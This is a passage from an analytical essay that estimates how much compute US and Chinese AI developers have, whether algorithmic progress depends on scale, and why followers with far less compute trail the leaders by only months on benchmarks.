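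A developer that stopped adding chips would lose the part of progress that came from scaling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the MIT results to compare progress with and without scaling. As training runs grew, software efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 operations, it doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer itself. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of software, the slower pace would cut OpenAI's r from 0.95 to about 0.5.

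Ho thinks software progress across all of training is closer to tenfold than threefold a year, which would roughly double r and so almost cancel the effect of scale. He calls the net effect unclear, but on balance his research left him thinking a software explosion is less likely.

The MIT result needs to be treated with caution. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the group extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured data at 10^16 operations. The experiments also cover only pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which he attributes more to better data than to scale.

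It is uncertain whether better data and later phases of training also need scale. The most important recent method in those phases is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. A model has to succeed some of the time before there is anything to reward, and small models stop improving far sooner than large ones. Forethought therefore expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, but knows of no clean measurement of this.

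### Can small runs find these ideas?

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past advances into those that help at any size and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three advances of the first kind together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the second kind saves a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and credits it with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains. He concludes that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. However, an idea can help more at scale and still be easy to discover in a small run.

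But nearly all the advances he found in the second group were the transformer and designs derived from it, so the conclusion rests largely on one event, and the MIT experiments don't support the conclusion in that case. In their small runs the transformer already beat the LSTM severalfold, with about a ten-millionth of the compute of a notable 2023 model. A researcher with a few chips could have seen that it was better, and a second, larger run would have shown the advantage growing. Gundlach and colleagues did much the same, running their final experiments in three days on eight chips of an already old type. If their extrapolation is sound, it is a good example of the method Davidson hopes automated researchers will use, but if it isn't, the evidence that progress depends on scale is weaker too.

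But extrapolation has failed before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how developers should divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Their rule wasted little compute at the sizes they had tested but more and more at larger sizes, until a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla corrected it. Later researchers traced the mistake to three causes. The models were small, the team left some parameters out of its count, and it used a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run. More careful researchers, human or automated, could have avoided the last two without any more chips.

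Small tests can mislead in both directions. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Conversely, reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem before answering, would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it in 2019 would have had good reason to drop it.

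Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute developers needed to find 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with hardware capped at eight H100s, a top-end chip of 2023, or with total operations capped at the number used to train GPT-2. For the innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. But his count gives every innovation equal weight, and the MIT group found that a few account for most of the gains, so the half possible under these caps could account for much less than half of the progress.

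This evidence suggests that small runs are often enough to find a good idea but less often enough to establish its value. An automated researcher with good judgment would need fewer large runs but would still need some to avoid following another mistaken rule.

### What AI systems have done on limited budgets

Tests from 2026 give some idea of how well AI systems use small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results that developers published with their new models. The models generally did better on optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. Models have also become better at choosing what to try next. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, the company's Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models. However, the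 comparison comes from the company that sells the model.

METR's NanoGPT test is the closest thing to research on a fixed budget, and the agents' progress in it soon leveled off. Cunningham and colleagues say that many people have informally noticed the same pattern, and two of them have compared it to picking apples, where the low ones go first. This is some evidence that abundant labor can't keep finding improvements in a small, fixed setting.

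These tasks all have a clear goal and a score that arrives quickly, but none requires agents to predict whether a method that works in a small run will still work in one a thousand times larger, which is the step in dispute. The tests therefore measure how well AI systems use small experiments on tasks that need nothing larger. A more informative test would give agents a budget for small runs only, ask them to rank a set of methods, and then check the ranking in a large run. A developer could start with methods whose large-scale results it has never published.

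### Who gains from cheap experiments

If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs by the same factor for both developers, a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips still runs a fifth as many experiments. Its speed relative to the leader and its eventual lag in calendar time therefore stay the same.

The software gap gets wider because the leader's better software now gives it more experiments as well as more researchers, so a head start helps more. If σ and γ × r are both below 1, the follower's software level settles at s^(r/(1 − γr)) times the leader's. With r = 1.2 and a follower that has half the leader's compute (s = 0.5), the leader's software ends up 2.3 times as good if γ = 0 and 8 times as good if γ = 0.5. At the same r, if γ is above 0.83, the leader's advantage keeps growing, as it does when labor can replace experiments.

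If the best ideas help only at scale, the follower also gains less from each one. On the MIT group's fitted curves, a developer with training runs five times as large gained 1.9 times as much from switching to the transformer. The follower would also tend to find such ideas later, because their advantage is harder to see in smaller runs. But finding them takes less skill once its own runs have grown. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026. A follower whose chip supply keeps growing can therefore expect to find these ideas eventually, but it has little chance of finding them first.

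To gain ground, the follower has to get more from each chip than the leader does. At s = 1/5 and equal software, a compute-bound follower matches the leader's research effort if its experiments need a fifth as much compute to give the same information. If σ is 1 and the inputs have equal weights, its experiments must give the same information with a 25th as much compute, because the follower also has a fifth as many AI researchers.

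A lab short of compute has a reason to look for methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has found some for training. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Those figures leave out the experiments that led up to the final runs, so they don't show that DeepSeek's research was equally efficient. Josephson also notes that the most valuable of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so a lab with more compute that learned them could expect to gain at least as much as DeepSeek did.

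## How much compute do American and Chinese developers have, and in how many hands?

Published estimates of China's compute as a fraction of America's range from about 1/14 to 1/5. Most of the difference comes from what people count. Some count the chips that Chinese companies own, others the chips inside China, and others every chip that Chinese developers can use, including those they rent abroad.

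Nearly everyone measures compute in H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an AI chip introduced in 2022 by Nvidia, the largest American designer of such chips. To convert another chip, researchers divide its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed to sell in China while complying with American export controls, counts as 0.15.

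### National totals

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips, China had 15% and other countries had 10%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In May 2025, the United States still had about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters, and China had 15%.

A newer estimate has replaced this split. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to work out where AI compute had gone since 2022, and put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That lowers s between the two countries from 1/5 to about 1/7. Part of the change may come from the method, because the earlier split relied on a list of clusters, which includes only those researchers have found.

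America's share of new chips is also growing. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project's own earlier spending figures imply a similar gap. It reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that compute cost them about 60% more than it would have without sanctions. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies were acquiring about a sixth as much new compute as American ones.

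China's share is smaller if we count only what its companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch infers chip sales from chip makers' reported revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The ratio of 1/14 between the Chinese and American shares exaggerates the gap, because the American companies rent some of their chips to Chinese developers and the Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips.

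ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about China and technology, estimates each source of compute separately.

| Source of China's compute | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
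| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

These categories largely explain why the published shares differ. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. China's legal imports and the chips of Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, come to about 1.2 million, or 6% of the world total. That is roughly what Epoch counts as Chinese-owned. Smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese makers bring the stock inside China to 1.8 million, or 9%, close to the share that Epoch derived from customs records. Including rented chips, Chinese developers can use 14% of the world total, about a sixth as much as everyone else.

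### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found indictments and press investigations describing almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Epoch scaled this up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

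Epoch's median is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful generation. Using Epoch's median would raise China's total only from 2.8 million to about 3 million.

Trade statistics support part of this estimate. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, the gap of about $3 billion would buy 130,000 to 170,000 H100e. The gap also suggests that China's import records include some smuggled chips, so Epoch's customs-based share may already count them.

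Rented compute is much harder to estimate because cloud companies don't disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk combined reports on data centers serving ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia with guesses about smaller deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is more than half of the 16 million H100e that the main American cloud providers hold, so it is best read as a limit on what is possible.

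ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to distant data centers. A reader disagreed, and the objection seems right, because if a whole training run takes place in one data center, the researchers' distance from it matters little. The reader thought Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

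ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand for compute, in Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino calculates that running AI models for Chinese companies and users keeps 237,000 H100e busy at all times. He divides this by 55%, his estimate of how busy such chips are, and adds 128,000 H100e for training, which gives about 558,000. He then divides by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's chips that are working at a given moment. The result is 2.8 million H100e, the same as the supply estimate.

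The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considers values from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e. The method also seems to count idle time twice, since the 20% already covers chips that sit idle between requests or training runs. He estimates that about 270,000 H100e are running on average, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

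An official figure falls between the two. Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure is for 16-bit calculations, the usual basis for such statistics in China, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

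### What H100 equivalents leave out

H100 equivalents measure only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Running a finished model, whether for customers or as an automated researcher, also depends heavily on how much memory the chip has and how fast it can read that memory. A follower's share of compute for running AI researchers can therefore differ from its share of compute for experiments, even if it uses the same chips for both.

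Epoch has built an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work on long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied half of the arithmetic but 73% of the capacity on the index, so for the same amount of arithmetic they could serve about 2.7 times as many requests as other chips.

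That should widen the American lead, since ChinaTalk's list of legal Chinese purchases contains no Blackwell chips, and China gets them only by smuggling or renting. The H20 works in China's favor, because it has far more memory bandwidth than its arithmetic speed suggests. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users, yet the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100e. Counting each as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The American total would also rise on a measure that accounted for memory, so the net effect on s is unclear.

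Both measures describe what chips could do in theory. When Epoch checked its index against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half the predicted output. It is also uncertain how close Huawei's chips come to their rated speeds in practice. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China only when measured by those ratings.

Chip age matters much less. The oldest chips in ChinaTalk's count, the A100s and A800s that China bought before late 2023, account for only about 100,000 of the 2.8 million H100e, so the total would hardly change if all of them had failed. American fleets are very young. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so more than three quarters of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

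The delay between buying a chip and switching it on matters more. Epoch estimates that only about 70% of Google's compute and about 75% of Meta's was running at the end of 2025. Estimates based on sales therefore overstate what either country could use on a given day.

### What one developer can use

Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses only about 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and products such as search and advertising use part of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The table gives Epoch's estimates for the five American laboratories with the most compute, including the compute they use to serve customers.

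| Laboratory | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% range, 2025 | Compared with OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 390,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 91% |
| Anthropic | 210,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 250,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 57% |
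| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 200,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 35% |

Together the five used about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 30% of all the compute sold.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e.

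Epoch had less evidence for Anthropic and relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. To explain the lower spending, Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year and that its chips may be cheaper. The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend partly on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips, so we can't tell from the data whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

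These positions can change within months because laboratories rent compute from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, $1.25 billion a month for all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the larger Colossus 2. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google starting in October. Both deals shifted compute from SpaceXAI to competitors, although SpaceX kept building. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025 and about half of OpenAI's average quarterly budget for 2026.

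No comparable table exists for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American laboratories so far, because its researchers know that industry better. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute. A full 1% at the end of that year would have been 200,000 H100e, a ninth of OpenAI's total. With compute doubling every 7 months, the lag formula gives an eventual lag of about 22 months for a ninefold gap, far longer than measured lags.

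### Pooling China's chips in one project

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a close race depends on China concentrating its chips better than the United States does. When the group wrote, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, though it didn't use all of it for AI, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%.

In the scenario, China starts pooling its compute in 2026 and by 2027 has two thirds of its stock, or 10% of the world's compute, in one project. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, so s is between 1/2 and 2/3. The group chose these assumptions to favor China and expected a wider American lead if China pooled more slowly or the United States enforced its export controls better.

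If compute doubles every 7 months, the lag formula gives four to seven months for that share, slightly longer than the scenario's three to six. A somewhat shorter lag makes sense because China also steals algorithms and finished models in the scenario, which the formula leaves out. But compute has recently grown more slowly, by 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which is a doubling time of almost 9 months. At that pace the formula gives five to nine months, so the scenario's lag depends more on theft.

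China has shown no public sign of pooling its chips on this scale. Corvino's tally divides Chinese training demand among five large companies, ten smaller laboratories and five state or military groups. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba each have their own projects abroad. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

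A project with 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would have needed 2 million H100e. With OpenAI's mix of chips, that would take about 2.2 gigawatts, more than seven times the 286 megawatts that Cottier and Bye give as the upper limit on power for AI at Horinger. Huawei's chips are less efficient and would need even more. China wouldn't have to put all the chips on one site, since experiments can run in many places at once. A secret project spread over dozens of ordinary data centers would be hard to detect, but it would be difficult to hide taking most of the chips from the country's largest companies.

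The American half of the forecast hasn't come true either. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 9% of the compute sold worldwide, or perhaps 12% of the compute that was running. If its compute triples in 2026, in line with its planned spending, and the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, its share of the compute sold will be about 10%. To reach 15%, OpenAI's compute would have to grow 4.5-fold, as it did in 2025.

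Both shares turned out lower than the group expected, so the ratio between them would still be similar to the expected one if China pooled its chips. Two thirds of the 1.8 million H100e inside China is 1.2 million, or 70% of OpenAI's compute, which gives a lag of under four months. If China could also pool two thirds of the chips it rents abroad, the project would have slightly more compute than OpenAI.

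This advantage would last only while American compute stayed divided. If Google gave DeepMind every chip it owns, the Chinese project would have about a quarter of DeepMind's compute, which implies a lag of about 14 months. But Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and much of its own business to do this. The American government would have a strong reason to ask for something similar if it learned that China had pooled its chips.

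### Compute left for research

The compute that laboratories have left after serving customers can matter as much as their total. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or roughly 900,000 H100e, for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest served its products, which have around a billion users. Research took a larger share in 2024.

Google doesn't publish the split for DeepMind. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly AI research, compared with OpenAI's research and development budget of $19 billion. Google also pays much less for compute because it designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100e for research and training.

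Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If it divided its chips the same way, it used at least 600,000 H100e for these purposes, or two thirds of OpenAI's figure. DeepMind may therefore have had the most research compute of the three, even if OpenAI had the most compute overall.

Chinese laboratories seem to have less compute left over for research. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting daily demand took most of Chinese laboratories' compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic could put large amounts into research on the next generation of models. Lin was in a good position to know, but he gave no breakdown. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, and a laboratory with fewer customers might be under less pressure.

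Using a smaller share of compute for research could lengthen the lag considerably. Suppose a Chinese developer has 40% of the leader's compute and uses a fifth of it for research, while the leader uses half. The Chinese developer has 16% of the leader's research compute. With a 7-month doubling time, its eventual lag is more than 18 months, compared with about 9 if both used the same share for research.

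Corvino's estimates fit Lin's description. He puts compute for training and research in all of China at 128,000 H100e. That is less than a quarter of the 558,000 he thinks the country needs as a minimum, and about a seventh of what OpenAI alone used for the same purposes. But he based this estimate on the reported size of one DeepSeek training run, which he increased by half because he suspected underreporting. He allowed only about a sixth of the total for research separate from producing models. That looks low, because experiments and other work took several times as much compute as final training runs at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Even four times his estimate would be little more than half of what OpenAI used for training and research.

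Moving chips from customers to research may also help Chinese developers less than you would expect from their total compute. Corvino notes that training needs China's best chips, such as the H800 and smuggled Blackwells. The H20 is much better suited to serving users, so moving H20s from customers to experiments would help a laboratory little. The H20s could still run automated researchers.

A national project could avoid Lin's problem by serving no customers. If it had 1.2 million H100e and about three quarters of them were running, it would have as much compute for research as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By Corvino's figures, the 600,000 H100e left over in China would have been enough to meet demand at the time, which required about 430,000. But he notes that the world's use of AI has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand grew that fast in 2026 and models still took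 as much compute to run, meeting it would require about 2.2 million H100e by the end of the year, more than all the compute inside China at the start of the year.

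## If compute decides the lead, why are developers with far less of it only months behind?

Chinese developers together have about a seventh of America's compute. If AI systems did all the research, compute doubled every seven months and neither country learned from the other, that gap would leave China about 20 months behind. Yet evaluators who compared models in 2026 found lags of four to eight months.

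Either the evaluators underestimated the gap, or Chinese developers had help that the calculation leaves out. Some kinds of help would disappear once AI does the research, and others depend on what the leading developers choose to share, so the explanation affects how long the lag is likely to stay small.

### What the evaluators compared

The strongest open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are Chinese. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months, or 7 points. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If 2.7 times the compute adds 6.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then an 8-point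 gap corresponds to only 3.4 times the compute.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports another Epoch estimate, an average lag of seven months for Chinese models over a longer period.

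On cyber tasks, the followers' results are similar or worse. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on these tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, on turning software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 beat an earlier Z.ai model but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models, because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

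Some widely quoted figures make the performance gap between the United States and China look almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in 2026, even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). According to the index, the investment figures probably understate Chinese spending because they miss state funds.

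The 2.7% compares two scores, 1,503 and 1,464, on Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Arena scores have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. A 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on another benchmark, LiveBench. That figure compares one Chinese model with one American model, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

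### Tests that miss part of the gap

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models from two months earlier, rather than eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and some of them were not public. A test can't show a large lead if every good model scores near the maximum. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96%. On one mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%.

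The gap was much wider on harder and less familiar tasks. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On cyber challenges, they scored 32% and 71%. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions private may run Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which serve degraded versions.

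The calendar lag doesn't show how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The lag will also be longer if it is measured just before the leader's next release than if it is measured just after the follower's.

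Kimi K3's standing depended heavily on the date of the comparison. When it was released in July, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in Arena's front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The policy researcher Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up.

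These measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A leading developer can use such a model for its own research for months before anyone includes it in a comparison.

Correcting for weak public tests could raise the estimated lag from four months to eight. That would reconcile Epoch's figure with CAISI's, but eight months is still less than half of 20 months.

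### Skilled people and old chips

The 20-month figure assumes that AI systems do all the research. In 2026 people still did much of it, and Chinese developers have plenty of skilled people. A Stanford analysis cited by Ostrovsky found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work. Judging by the authors at a leading conference, China also produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, though many of them work in America. Anthropic describes the talent in Chinese laboratories as world-class.

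Suppose both countries have the same number of equally good researchers, staff grow 2.3-fold a year as OpenAI's did, and labor and compute have equal weights with σ = 1. Under the formulas from earlier sections, China's software would then be about 12 months behind at s = 1/7, instead of 20. This improvement would disappear once AI systems did the researchers' work.

Chips bought before the export controls tightened explain much less. The US restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022 and extended its controls on AI chips in 2023. By the end of 2025, chips bought before late 2023 made up less than 4% of the compute Chinese developers could use.

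The old chips could still matter indirectly, because a lag takes years to reach its full size. If Chinese developers had been level with American ones in October 2022 and had a fifth of the compute from then on, the formula with λ = 0.5 would put them about 13 months behind by April 2026. CAISI measured a lag of eight months at that point. The starting assumption is generous to China, because American models still led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023.

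### Developers with more compute that trail

American laboratories don't rank in order of compute either. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch index in July 2025. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Also in July, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 with about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. On the estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, a hundredfold difference should be worth about 30 points, but Grok 4 scored less than two points higher than Qwen3-235B.

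The comparison is rough because Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But an estimate would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for these models' compute to line up with their scores.

Similar mismatches appear between whole companies. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had 84% as much compute as Anthropic. Its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 in April 2026, slightly less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking of public models in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic had rented much more compute by then, so the 2025 ratio with OpenAI is out of date.

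These cases rule out a strict ranking by compute, though they involve fairly small compute ratios. With equal software and λ = 0.5, a developer with 68% of OpenAI's compute can match its speed if its research process is 1.2 times as productive. SpaceXAI, with 35%, would need a process 1.7 times as productive. Differences in staff, judgment or choice of methods could easily produce gaps of that size. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would need to be 2.6 times as productive.

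Chinese developers may be getting more from each chip. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs across the seven ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. But those costs are based on developers' prices, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency, and a low running cost is weak evidence of how efficiently a developer does research.

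Training compute is a better guide. Qwen3-235B scored five points higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released about two weeks later and trained with nearly the same compute. The margins of error overlap here too, and OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

Even reliable figures for training compute couldn't show how much of a developer's efficiency came from skill and how much from copying. A developer that trains on an American model's answers benefits from the compute that went into that model, so its own training run looks more efficient than it was.

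### How much diffusion could explain

Diffusion covers everything the follower gains from the leader's work, whether by reading its papers, hiring its staff, imitating its products or stealing its secrets. Most of the argument in 2026 was about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models this way, according to The Korea Times.

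Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs, and that they use American models as tools in their own research. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in making these claims, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation, but nobody has published an estimate of how much bigger.

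If everything American developers learned about algorithms reached China at once, Chinese models would still come from training runs a seventh as large. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and software improving threefold, those models would be about nine months behind. That is the smallest lag that diffusion of algorithms alone could produce, and it is close to the eight months that CAISI measured.

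So rapid diffusion of algorithms could explain most of the difference between 20 months and eight. It couldn't explain a lag of four months without another factor, such as distillation from the leader's models or benchmarks that understate the gap.

### Gan's model of a follower that copies

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes the most explicit model of this process, which he built to study how long a country could safely pause AI development. The follower advances in two ways:

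dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, on a scale from 0 (an AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field).

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ because compute grows. As in his *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so the speed at a given capability doubles every year. Better models also speed up research, by a factor of ten as capability rises from 0 to 1, and the function φ represents this effect.

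The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. A follower gains more from diffusion the further behind it is, and nothing if it catches up.

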